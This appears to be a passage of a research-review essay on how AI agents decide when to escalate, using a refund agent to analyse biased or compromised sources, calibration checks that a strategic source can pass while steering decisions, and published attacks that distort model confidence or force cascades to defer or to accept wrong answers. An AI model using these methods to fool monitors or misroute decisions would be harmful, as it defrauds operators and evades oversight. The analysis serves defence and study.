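All of this assumes that the agent knows who wrote each message. A successful prompt injection breaks that assumption, so the agent treats a customer's cheap talk as if it came from a more credible source.

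### Evidence that a source can withhold but not fake

Some sources can't lie but can leave things out. A fraud-checking service might hold test records signed by an independent laboratory, which it can show or hide but not alter. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why hiding them may not help. In its example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and any statement about the contents must be true. If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller who says nothing should expect buyers to assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

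Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misreport it. Buyers assume that anything missing is as unfavorable as it could be, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

The result is weaker for an agent with only two actions. An apple seller gets a higher price for every extra apple, but the service gains nothing by proving that a request is 98% likely to be right if the agent would have paid anyway. Suppose the requests fall into four equally common groups with true probabilities of 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%. The average is 77%, so an agent that assumes the average when it sees no record pays every request, at an average cost of $9.20 each. The service then has no reason to disclose its records. The shop can change this by instructing the agent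 to escalate unless it sees a record that justifies payment. The service then shows its records for the two better groups, and the average cost falls to $6.20, the same as if the agent knew every probability.

Milgrom points out that the argument requires the buyer to detect concealment, which in effect means verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. If the service sometimes has no record for an honest reason, perhaps because a type of request is new, the skeptical agent will escalate sound requests.

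A worse problem is that the agent must know which way the source is biased. Reading silence as bad news helps prevent suppressed escalations when the source wants refunds paid, but an attacker who wants escalations could exploit the rule by blocking the records. The skeptical agent would then escalate all four groups at $10 a request, more than the $9.20 cost with no signal.

If the receiver can't verify a biased sender's statements, the sender conveys nothing unless it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Commitment can have the opposite effect when the receiver can verify the statements, because skepticism pushes a sender without commitment toward full disclosure, while one that can commit may choose a vaguer rule. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested these predictions on people. Subjects responded to commitment in the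 predicted directions, though not always by the predicted amounts. Some senders paid too little attention to whether they were committed, and revealed too much when their information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't. A language model might make different mistakes from these human subjects.

### A source that an attacker may have compromised

The senders so far were always biased. A more common worry is a truthful source that an attacker may have taken over. Let λ be the probability that an attacker controls the fraud-checking service. The uncompromised service labels right refunds "safe" and wrong ones "doubtful", while an attacker in control labels everything "safe".

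Right refunds always get a "safe" label, and wrong ones get it with probability λ. The chance that a "safe" refund is right is therefore

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4λ),

which is the earlier formula with λ in place of x. It stays at 75% or more while λ is at most one half. The refund agent should thus go on acting on "safe" labels even if the chance of a compromise is almost 50%. Its expected cost is $4 + $12λ, so a 10% chance of compromise raises the cost from $4 to $5.20, and a 30% chance raises it to $7.60. Both are well below the $10 cost of ignoring the service. Above one half, the agent should ignore the label and escalate everything.

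An agent with more to lose should stop relying on the source at a much lower λ. The largest tolerable λ is the prior odds of being right divided by R − 1. A 60% prior gives odds of 1.5, so the limit is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 50% for the refund agent, 17% when R is 10 and 3% when R is 50. If the attacker instead tries to force escalations by labeling everything "doubtful", and the prior is 90%, the refund agent should escalate on that label only while λ is at most one third.

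Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a more calculating sender, who designs the official reports and sometimes replaces them. In their example, a head of state who wants a firm to invest commissions a report from the central bank. With some probability the bank resists pressure and reports as announced; otherwise the leader chooses the message. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, a small one if it is between 25% and 75% sure, and none if it is less than 25% sure. Before the report, it is 50% sure.

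If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the vague report no longer persuades the firm to make the large investment, so the leader does best to commission a fully accurate one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

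The refund agent can't benefit in this way, because it has only two actions. A service that designs its own rule compensates for the risk of compromise. If λ is 30%, it writes an official rule that labels 29% of wrong refunds "safe", so that half of them get the label overall. The agent's cost is $10 at every λ from zero to one half, so the risk of compromise costs the shop nothing extra here. The shop gains from the service only if someone other than the biased party sets the official rule. An agent with a third option, such as asking the customer for another photograph, might benefit from mistrust as the firm does.

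Lipnowski and colleagues also show that a small loss of credibility can abruptly end a sender's influence. In the central bank example, the firm's average investment falls from 4/3 to 1 as soon as the bank's independence drops below two-thirds. The refund agent pays 80% of requests when λ is exactly one half and none when it is slightly higher. The shop's expected cost does not jump, because following the label and ignoring it both cost $10 at that point. So an attacker who expects the shop to learn how often the service is compromised has a reason to interfere only occasionally.

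The expected cost also does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a week and λ is 10%. If the attacker interferes with each request independently, the weekly cost will usually be close to $5,200. If the attacker controls the service either for the whole week or not at all, the expected cost is the same, but the shop has a 90% chance of paying $4,000 and a 10% chance of paying $16,000, compared with $10,000 for reviewing every request.

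This calculation depends on a good estimate of λ. An agent that puts λ at 10% treats a "safe" label as 94% reliable. If an intruder controls the service all the time, that agent still pays every request, at $16 each, and the shop loses as much as it would if the agent had never suspected the source. An agent that can't estimate λ might instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case cost over a range of plausible values.

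## Does checking a source's track record stop the steering?

The limits on a biased source hold only if the agent knows how that source turns facts into figures. A shop rarely knows this about a supplier and never knows it about an intruder. But it can compare the fraud-checking service's past figures with the outcomes, and act on new figures only while the two match. It doesn't need to know the service's methods or motives to do this. This check limits the shop's losses, but a biased source can pass it and still steer the agent as far as it could by committing to a published rule.

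### The calibration test

To test a source for calibration, the shop groups the source's past forecasts by stated probability. For each group, it measures the gap between that probability and the share of cases in which the event happened. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. The source passes if this average, called the calibration error, is within a set tolerance.

Jain and Perchet illustrate the test with ten days of weather, five of them rainy. The chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The table compares three ways of forecasting these days.

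| Forecasts | Rain on days with the higher forecast | Rain on days with the lower forecast | Result at a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (truthful) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Pass |
| 60% or 40% (coarse) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Pass |
| 100% or 0% (extreme) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Fail |

The extreme forecasts are off by 20 points in both groups. The coarse forecasts have no calibration error, but they are much less useful for planning.

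A forecaster can produce coarse forecasts by pooling truthful ones. For example, it can group two 80% days with every 20% day and announce the average, 60%, for all of them. Statisticians call the result a mean-preserving contraction, because the overall average stays the same while the forecasts move closer together. Jain and Perchet prove that if the long-run frequencies are stable, a source can pass the test with any pooling of this kind that uses finitely many values. It can't pass with anything else. No group of 80% and 20% days averages 100%, so extreme forecasts like that eventually fail.

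### What a source can gain while passing

Suppose that out of every 1,000 refund requests, 300 have a 95% chance of being legitimate and 700 have a 60% chance, and only the fraud-checking service can tell them apart. If the service reports truthfully, the agent pays the 300 at an average cost of $2 each and escalates the 700 at $10 each, so the shop's average cost is $7.60 per request.

A service that wants refunds paid can group all 300 of the better requests with 400 of the others and report 75% for the whole group. It reports 60% for the remaining 300. The agent now pays 700 requests and escalates 300, so the escalation rate falls from 70% to 30%. The average cost rises to $10, the same as if the shop had ignored the service and escalated everything. The service's record is still perfect, because 285 + 240 = 525 of the 700 grouped requests are right, exactly 75%.

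Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that an informed source facing this test can do exactly as well as it could by committing to a rule in advance. Even an intruder can therefore steer the agent as far as a committed source could, if it is patient enough to maintain a record that passes the test.

The test also protects the shop. If the stated figures match the frequencies, paying any group of requests with a figure of 75% or more costs at most $10 per request on average. An agent that trusts a calibrated source therefore never has a higher average cost than its no-signal cost, even if it doesn't know the source's rule or the true prior.

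How far the source can steer the agent depends on what it knows. A service that knew the outcome of every request could report 75% for many more of them and get 94% of all requests paid. One that couldn't tell the requests apart would have to report the overall average of 70.5% every time, and the agent would escalate them all. Both services would pass the test. Jain and Perchet build on a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the underlying process, so a good record is not evidence of expertise.

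The theorem assumes that the source would lose considerably more by failing the test than it could gain by misreporting. This may be true of a supplier with a long contract to lose, but an attacker who plans to steal for a week and disappear has no reason to care about their track record.

### What a tolerance for error allows

A shop has to tolerate some calibration error, because even a truthful source will have some by chance. In the refund example, a truthful service would have a calibration error of about 0.04 on a record of 100 requests, 0.013 on 1,000 and 0.004 on 10,000. The shop has to set its tolerance above these levels or it will keep rejecting truthful sources.

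*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a biased source should use a given tolerance for calibration error. If the source cares only about how the receiver responds, it should make its high forecasts overconfident, its low forecasts underconfident and those in between exactly calibrated. If it gains nothing from low forecasts, as with the service that wants refunds paid, it has no reason to make them underconfident. That service should keep its 60% reports accurate and use the whole tolerance to add weak requests to those it reports at 75%.

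Each extra request is right 60% of the time but is given a figure of 75%, a gap of 15 points. An error tolerance of 0.01 lets the service add 0.01 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7% of all requests. Paying one of these costs the shop $6 more than reviewing it, so each 0.01 of tolerance raises the average cost by 40 cents. At a tolerance of 0.02, the agent pays 83% of requests and the average cost is $10.80. At 0.045, it pays them all and the average cost is $11.80.

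The shop is now worse off than it would be with no signal, an outcome that exact calibration prevented. The problem is much worse when the record is short. With a record of 100 requests, a tolerance loose enough to pass a typical truthful source is almost loose enough to let a dishonest source get every request paid.

Feng and Tang point out that ordinary training often makes neural networks overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, so an auditor may not be able to recognize manipulation by its pattern. They also construct a case in which a larger tolerance helps the receiver by changing which forecasts the source prefers to send. The refund agent gets no such benefit, because its costs rise from the first 0.01 of tolerance.

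The shop could instead set its tolerance in dollars. *Calibration Decision Loss*, described in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), measures how much payoff a decision maker loses by trusting miscalibrated forecasts, in the worst case across many possible decisions. A version for a single decision suits the refund agent better. Reporting 99% for a 95% request would then add no loss, because the agent should pay that request anyway. Reporting 75% for a 72% request would add the full loss from changing the agent's decision. Chance errors still affect this measure, so the shop still needs a long record.

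A better fix is for the agent to use the source's past accuracy instead of its stated confidence. If requests marked 75% have been right only 72% of the time, the agent can treat the next one as a 72% case and escalate it.

*Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) studies a receiver like this, who doesn't know the source's rule and relies on a finite record of its messages and the outcomes. If the service aimed for exactly 75%, about half of all large records would fall below 75% by chance, and in those cases the agent would escalate the whole pile. The service does better to aim higher, for example at 78%, where a record of 700 requests from the pile will fall below 75% only about 3% of the time. But it can then include only 283 weak requests instead of 400. When the record comes out above 75%, the agent pays 58% of requests and the shop's average cost is $9.30 instead of $10.

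As the record grows, the service can shrink its margin, and its payoff approaches the full persuasion payoff. Sood and Best prove that in the prosecutor and judge example, the prosecutor sends the most informative signal when the record is finite. More data would help the judge if the prosecutor's behavior were fixed, but it also lets the prosecutor leave a smaller margin. In other cases, a short record can backfire. Even a sender who shares the receiver's interests may group rare cases with common ones when there are too few examples to teach the receiver the difference.

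### Calibration for one decision

Full calibration is hard to check when forecasts cover many possible outcomes, such as dozens of skin diseases. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be right only in ways that matter to a given set of decisions. In the version that later papers use, the shop needs to check just two averages. The average forecast must equal the share of requests that are right, both among requests where the forecast favors paying and among those where it favors escalating.

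Zhao and colleagues show that this lets the agent calculate its average cost correctly before it sees any outcomes. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this also guarantees that the agent couldn't have done better by escalating everything it paid or paying everything it escalated. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the agent knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated, it gets the best worst-case result by acting on them as if they were correct.

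These checks don't stop the steering. The service that reports 75% for all 700 requests in a pool is decision calibrated. The shop could predict its $10 average cost perfectly without learning that truthful reports would have cut it to $7.60. Tang and colleagues show that a sender limited to decision-calibrated forecasts can learn from past data to do nearly as well as a fully informed Bayesian sender using the same class of forecasts.

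A source that is decision calibrated for one pair of costs can also mislead the agent when those costs change. Suppose a source reports 90% confidence for half the requests and 80% for the other half, but the true figures are 70% and 100%. The reported and true figures both average 85%, so the source is decision calibrated for the refund agent, which pays every request at an average cost of $6. If the cost of a wrong refund then rises to $80, the threshold for paying becomes 87.5%. The agent now pays the requests reported at 90%, of which only 70% are right, and escalates those reported at 80%, which are all right. Its average cost is $17, compared with $10 if it ignored the source and escalated everything.

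The shop can avoid this by requiring decision calibration for every cost ratio. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the same as ordinary calibration, according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025). Zhao and colleagues prove a matching result for systems that either answer or reply "I don't know", which is equivalent to choosing between acting and escalating.

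If the shop can't verify this much, the agent should rely less on the figures. Kiyani and colleagues consider forecasts that are right on average only within bands, such as 70% to 80%. The safest policy for these is to replace each forecast with its band's average. If the shop has verified only the overall average of 70.5%, the agent should ignore the individual figures and escalate every request.

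### Agents that learn from past payoffs

Some agents keep a running total of what each action would have earned after each signal and choose the action with the best total, without testing forecasts. Jain and Perchet call these agents mean-based learners, a class that includes several standard learning algorithms. An informed source can do at least as well against such an agent as against one that uses the calibration test, and sometimes better.

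In their example, an event has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and the agent can take one of four actions. Two are bold, suited to probabilities near 0% or 100%, and two are cautious, suited to probabilities just below or just above 50%. Bold actions always earn the source 2 points. A cautious action earns it 4 points if the outcome is the one the agent thought less likely, and nothing otherwise. The source can average at most 2 points with calibrated forecasts.

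For the first half of the game, the source labels the 20% cases "low" and the 80% cases "high". The agent learns to act boldly on both labels, which earns the source 2 points a round. Then the source swaps the labels. The agent's record for "low" still contains the old 20% cases, so the measured frequency rises only gradually from 20% toward 50%. The agent becomes cautious but still leans toward the event not happening, even though its probability is now 80%. The source therefore earns 4 points in four out of five of these rounds, and its average over the whole game is 28/11, or about 2.5, points a round.

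This extra gain isn't possible with the refund agent because it has only two actions. Suppose the service first labels 300 of the 95% requests "safe". Paying them costs $8 less per request than escalating, so the label earns a credit of $2,400. The service can then use the label on 400 of the 60% requests, at a loss of $6 each, before escalating all the labeled requests would have cost less. The agent has paid 700 requests, just as it did under the calibration test. But all the harmful payments come at the end, so an intruder who takes over an honest service inherits its credit and can use it immediately.

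### When the shop can't see its errors

Every check so far depends on the shop eventually learning whether each conclusion was right. But the agent's own choices often determine which outcomes anyone records, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the problem arises because the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system the new one is meant to improve.

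A lender, for example, sees repayment only on loans that it grants. If its agent either approves loans or escalates them to an employee who usually refuses, a source that wants escalations can understate the quality of sound applicants with little risk of being caught, because nobody will find out that the refused applicants would have repaid.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly a system can go wrong if it learns only from the cases it accepts. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% who have a certain trait. Those applicants all repay, so retraining makes the model as confident in the trait as its design allows, and it keeps rejecting the other 90%. The example has no attacker, but an attacker would only need to get the model started on the wrong trait to cause the same failure.

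Missing outcomes also slow learning. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that sees the correct answer only when it makes one of its two possible predictions. On some problems, a learner with full feedback could stop making mistakes after a limited number, but this learner's mistakes keep growing with the square root of the number of cases. It makes roughly twice as many mistakes over four times as many cases.

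Refunds can have the opposite gap. An employee who reviews a request finds out whether it was sound, but a customer who gets an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to escalate from human reviews, which arrive late and cover only the cases it escalated. A source that wants refunds paid can exploit this gap by reporting at least 75% for every request. The agent then escalates nothing, so the shop has no record to contradict the source.

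Better statistics can only partly make up for missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues assume the worst about the unseen cases, within known limits, and in a simulated lending market this produced results close to those from training on complete data. But the method depends on knowing those limits. If the shop knows nothing about the outcomes of 300 of its 1,000 requests, all with a stated figure of 60%, those requests could add anything from zero to 0.18 to the source's calibration error, which is up to nine times a tolerance of 0.02.

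The agent can't make up for the missing outcomes by assessing itself, either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that existing methods for learning to defer rely on a system's ability to judge its own accuracy, which nobody can check on cases without outcomes. The shop needs outcomes from both groups, for instance from random audits of paid refunds.

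### Accurate on average, false where it matters

Even with every outcome on record, calibration describes only averages. Suppose the service knows which requests are genuine and has 50 accomplices making false claims. It mixes these claims with 950 genuine ones and reports 95% confidence in each of the 1,000. The report is exactly calibrated. The agent pays every claim, because the average cost of doing so is $2, far below the $10 cost of a review, and each accomplice gets $40. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration guarantees nothing about individual decisions.

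The shop could test calibration separately for different kinds of request, a stricter standard called multicalibration. If all 50 accomplices had new accounts, and new accounts made up 100 of the 1,000 requests, the test would show that the source was right about only half of the requests from new accounts. *Three Types of Calibration* places checks on subgroups between guarantees about the average and guarantees about each individual. Feng and Tang leave open how a biased source would best respond to such checks.

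An attacker can respond by spreading the false claims across groups that the shop doesn't test separately. The shop can add more groups, but small groups give noisy results. Among 20 requests correctly marked as 95% likely to be right, three or more will be wrong about 8% of the time by chance, so a shop that tested hundreds of such groups would get dozens of false alarms.

A long honest record can also let an attacker get more false claims through before a check catches them. Suppose the service has reported truthfully on 10,000 requests and its measured calibration error is zero, with a tolerance of 0.02. An attacker who then breaks in and marks false claims as 95% safe can get 215 in a row paid before the service fails the test. Each costs the shop $30 more than a review would have, or $6,450 in total. With a record of 1,000 requests, the attacker could get only 21 paid. The shop could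 test just the most recent requests, but a shorter record needs a looser tolerance to avoid failing honest sources.

Making the source bet on its forecasts gives some protection in individual cases. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) finds that the expected loss calculated from a forecast often differs from the true expected loss on a particular case, but that payments from bets with the forecaster can keep the total within the range the forecast implied. For a refund marked 95% safe, the shop might pay the service $2 and receive $40 if the refund proves wrong. The shop's cost is $2 whether or not the forecast was honest, so the intruder's 215 false claims would cost the service $8,170 and the shop nothing extra. The 50 accomplices would still get their money, because the shop's $2 payments on the 1,000 requests would exactly cover the service's losses. The service also pays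 out only if somebody discovers that a refund was wrong.

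## Can an attacker change a model's confidence score, and with it who handles the task?

Even if a confidence score was reliable on past requests, the person who writes the next request may be able to distort the score. A customer of the refund agent needs no dishonest supplier or break-in to do this, because the agent's score depends partly on what the customer submits. Security researchers call an input altered to mislead a model an "adversarial input". Most attacks that use one aim for a wrong answer, but an attacker can also try to change the score or who handles the task.

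### Ruining the score while the answers stay the same

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on neural networks that label the object in a photograph. Such a network gives each possible label a probability, and software commonly uses the highest one, known as the softmax score, as the confidence score. The attack slightly changed the pixels, which lowered the score of photographs the network labeled correctly and raised the score of those it labeled incorrectly, without changing any labels. One network, EfficientNet, labeled 77.67% of 50,000 test photographs correctly both before and after the attack.

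An operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the attack, but almost all of the 20% of labels with the highest confidence scores were now wrong. The attack changed no pixel by more than 0.5% of its brightness range. Averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, the error rate among the accepted photographs rose from 7% to 55%.

In that test the attacker had full access to the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attacker who could see only the labels the network produced and had to work out the pixel changes on other networks. With changes up to ten times as large, this attacker still raised the average error rate to 30% for EfficientNet and 46% for another network, ResNet50.

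Suppose the refund agent's conclusion is right on 800 of 1,000 requests. With a perfect confidence score, it would pay those 800 and escalate the other 200, at a cost of $2,000. If an attacker completely reversed the scores, the agent would pay the 200 wrong refunds, costing $8,000, and send the 800 right ones to the employee, costing another $8,000. Its conclusions would still be right 80% of the time, but the total cost would be $16,000, twice the cost of paying every request. Comparing the scores with outcomes would quickly expose the attack, but only if the shop finds out which of the refunds it paid were wrong.

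An attacker who wants to reverse the scores must know which answers are right. That is hard across many cases, but a customer making a false claim knows it is false. Galil and El-Yaniv add that some attacks wouldn't require this knowledge. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

Training the network itself to choose which cases to reject, as SelectiveNet does, gave no protection. In one test, an attack raised SelectiveNet's error rate on the images it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%. The most damaging version of the attack targeted the ordinary label probabilities, not the part of the network that decides on rejections, so keeping that part secret would probably not help much. Averaging the scores of several networks helped a little. When the attacker could see only labels, the average error rate was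 38% for a group of five ResNet50 networks, compared with 46% for one.

### Lowering the confidence that a model states

Language models can also state their confidence in words, so anyone who can read a reply can see whether a change to the prompt changed the stated confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used this to test attackers with no access to a model's internals. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with fewer tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning).

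The attacker could alter the user's question, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or a worked example that showed the model how to answer. Some attacks made small changes such as typos, synonyms or missing words. Others added a string of extra words to the system prompt, which affected every question. All of them aimed to lower the model's stated confidence.

The largest average drop in confidence was 29.5 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B with extra words in the system prompt, but this was far from typical. The same kind of attack lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points across all the Llama-3-8B tests and 1.6 points for GPT-3.5. Changing words in the questions lowered it by an average of 7.6 points for these two models and just under 5 points for each of the two larger ones.

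The attacks worked more unevenly than these averages suggest. When Obadinma and Zhu changed words in the questions, confidence fell on 42.5% of them, and on those it fell by an average of 17.6 points. A drop of that size would lower a stated confidence of 90% to about 72%, below the refund agent's threshold.

The word changes also altered 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones, and some attacks changed every right answer in a test. This makes the attacks a clumsy way to force escalations. If the refund agent's conclusion changes from "pay" to "refuse", the attacker has caused a different mistake, and an operator who checks accuracy is more likely to notice it than to notice Galil and El-Yaniv's attack.

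Stated confidence was hard to change partly because it depended so little on the question. Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from questions, starting with the most important, and average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. A refund agent with this fault would report high confidence even if most of a request were missing, and would act when it should escalate, even without an attacker.

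Asking the model to state its confidence at each step of its reasoning produced less inflated figures, but these were easier to lower. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence with this method fell from 63.6% to 52.9% when the words changed. With the simplest method, it fell only from 93.7% to 92.3%. An operator who replaces an overconfident signal with a more responsive one may therefore make the system's confidence score easier to attack.

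Explicit instructions about how confident to be shifted the model's confidence score much more than typos or synonyms did, so an attacker who can plant such instructions may not need subtle changes.

### Sending the task to the wrong expert

In learning to defer, a trained component decides who should handle each case. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked two-stage systems, in which designers first train the main model and the experts, then train an allocator that assigns each case to one of them. The attack slightly altered the input that the allocator saw. The experts' predictions stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy came from assigning cases to the wrong model or expert.

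An untargeted attack tries to keep a case away from the most suitable expert, while a targeted attack sends it to an expert the attacker chooses. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who earns a fee for each case and shares it with the attacker. A targeted attack could also overload one expert with work.

They tested both attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The simulated experts were right 94% of the time on the categories they covered, and one expert covered only a few. The table gives the share of photographs the whole system labeled correctly. SARD is a training method Montreuil and colleagues propose as a defense.

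| Condition | Standard system | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Targeted at expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Targeted at expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Targeted at the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

An allocator scores each expert and picks the one with the highest score. SARD penalizes the allocator during training whenever a small change to the input would change the gaps between these scores. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training brings the allocator close to the best possible worst-case result. The guarantee covers only input changes up to a size the designer chooses in advance.

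SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody attacks, so whether to use it depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of the photographs carries the untargeted attack, the standard system gets 72.8 − 55.6q percent right and SARD gets 67.0 − 17.2q. The two are equally accurate when q is about 15%, or about 10% for attacks that target the weak expert. A shop that expects one attack in a hundred requests would get more right answers without SARD, though it might still want the protection if each successful attack were very expensive.

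On the other two tasks, SARD worsened results much less when there was no attack. In predicting house prices, both systems had an average error of 0.17 without an attack. Under attack, the standard system's error reached 0.41, while SARD's never exceeded 0.18. In finding objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack, compared with 44.4 for the standard system, and 39.0 under an untargeted attack, compared with 9.7. On this task, SARD performs better overall once attackers alter about 2% of the inputs.

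Montreuil and colleagues tested only two-stage systems, so their results may not carry over to systems that train the model and the allocator together, such as Mozannar and Sontag's.

### Getting the expensive model at the operator's expense

In a model cascade, the operator wants to use the strong, expensive model sparingly, but a user may want its answer every time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forced Deferral* that a user can get the strong model's answer by putting a patterned border around a picture.

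The cascades answered multiple-choice questions about images. The weak model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and the strong model was a larger version of either. The border was 16 pixels wide on an image 448 pixels square, so it covered about 14% of the area and left the original picture complete in the middle. The attacker designed the border once and could then use it on any picture.

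The attacker needed the weak model's internal probabilities to design the border. Anyone can get these if the model's weights are public. The attacker did not know how the cascade measured confidence or where the operator had set the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried three measures: the probability of the chosen answer, the average probability of the words in the full reply, and the agreement among five sampled replies. All three tend to fall when the model spreads its probability over more possible words, so a single border could lower them all.

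On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the border cut Gemma's average answer probability from 0.87 to 0.04 and Qwen's from 0.73 to 0.09. The other measures fell less, with Gemma's average word probability dropping from 0.86 to 0.49 and the agreement among its replies from 0.55 to 0.30. Even these smaller drops sent nearly every question to the strong model, because the operator had set each threshold using ordinary questions.

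The answers improved as a result. In a Gemma cascade that normally escalated 10% of questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 55% on MMMU and from 74% to 90% on MMBench, a more general set, although the MMBench test had only 117 questions. The attacker gets better answers at the operator's expense. If the strong model costs 20 times as much as the weak one, the average cost of an attacked question rises from 3 to 21 times the price of the weak model.

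The operator might not notice. If one question in a hundred carried the border, the overall escalation rate would rise only from 10% to 10.9%. User complaints wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the users who cause it get better answers.

A border designed on one set of questions worked almost as well on the other two. Blurring the whole picture had little effect on escalation, so the border did not work simply by making the picture harder to read. Adding a text instruction to the question had a moderate effect.

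A router is a related system that picks a model before any model has answered. Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Shafran and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which altered inputs changed the router's choice of model without lowering the quality of the answers. So operators can't avoid the problem just by choosing the model earlier.

### Making a cascade keep its wrong answers

An attacker can also make the weak model give a wrong answer and the cascade accept it, which is the more dangerous direction. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, tested both directions on text cascades. In these cascades, a separate small model called the decision module reads the question and the weak model's answer and decides whether the answer is good enough. The attacker could only add text to the end of a question, and designed this text to affect both the weak model and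 the decision module.

The largest effects across nine datasets and 33 cascades were an 84.6% loss in accuracy, a 148.9% increase in token cost and a 108.9% increase in running time. Token cost measures how much text the models process, weighted by their price. These percentages appear to be relative changes, because elsewhere the paper records a fall from 78% to 21% as a loss of 73.1%. The next table shows more typical results from three text-classification tasks.

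| Task | Measure | No attack | Suppressed escalation | Forced escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Accuracy | 78% | 23% | 63% |
| | Token cost | 13.4 | 7.3 | 22.5 |
| Court rulings | Accuracy | 71% | 21% | 67.5% |
| | Token cost | 14.1 | 4.8 | 19.5 |
| News topics | Accuracy | 78% | 19.5% | 70.5% |
| | Token cost | 17.4 | 5.8 | 24.2 |

Forcing escalation raised costs by 38% to 67% on these tasks, less than half the maximum. Suppressing escalation came closer to its maximum, with relative accuracy losses of 70% to 75%. Unlike the border around a picture, the added text lowered accuracy even when it forced escalations, partly because it also caused the strong model to make mistakes.

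Sun and colleagues measured the attack's effect on each part of one cascade. The weak model's accuracy fell from 48% to 16% and the strong model's from 76% to 63%, while the accuracy of the whole cascade fell from 78% to 21%. Escalating every attacked question would have given 63% accuracy, so 42 of the 57 percentage points lost came from accepting the weak model's wrong answers. The decision module chose correctly 86.5% of the time before the attack but only 18% of the time afterward, well below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

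Sun and colleagues show why a cascade can do worse than its strongest model. The extra error rate is the share of questions on which the cascade stops early, multiplied by the gap between the two models' error rates on those questions. Suppose a cascade stops early on half its questions, and on these the weak model's error rate is 10% and the strong model's would be 5%. The cascade's overall error rate is then 2.5 percentage points higher than the strong model's. If an attack raises the two models' rates to 80% and 30%, the difference grows to 25 points. An attacker can also widen it by making the cascade stop early more often.

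The attack also worked on cascades the attacker had never seen. Sun and colleagues designed the added text on one cascade and used it unchanged on others made from different models, where accuracy fell from 82–86% to 37–53%. On cascades of commercial models the attacker could reach only through an online interface, accuracy fell from 91–94% to 74–76%.

The attack on commercial models lowered the average cost by 15% to 45%, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as raising costs. Costs fell, as one would expect when fewer questions reach the expensive model, so an operator who watches only the bill would mistake the attack for a saving. Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring for unusual patterns of escalation, which here would include too few escalations as well as too many.

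### Is confidence easier to raise or to lower?

The studies gave their attackers very different levels of access, so their results don't show directly which direction is easier.

| System attacked | What the attacker could change | What the attacker needed | Direction tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Pixels | Full access or just the labels, plus the right answers | Both |
| Stated confidence | Question, system prompt or worked example | The model's replies | Lower only |
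| Expert allocator | The input, slightly | The allocator's scores and the cost of using each expert | Away from the best expert or toward a chosen one |
| Image cascades | A border around the picture | The weak model's internal probabilities | Lower only |
| Text cascades | Text after the question | Full access to one cascade, none to the others | Both |

More of the evidence on language models concerns lowering confidence than raising it. Liu and colleagues lowered two kinds of internal score and the agreement among repeated answers, while Obadinma and Zhu lowered stated confidence. The evidence for raising confidence comes from image classifiers and from Sun and colleagues' decision modules, which judge another model's answer. None of these studies tested raising the confidence that a language model states in its own answer.

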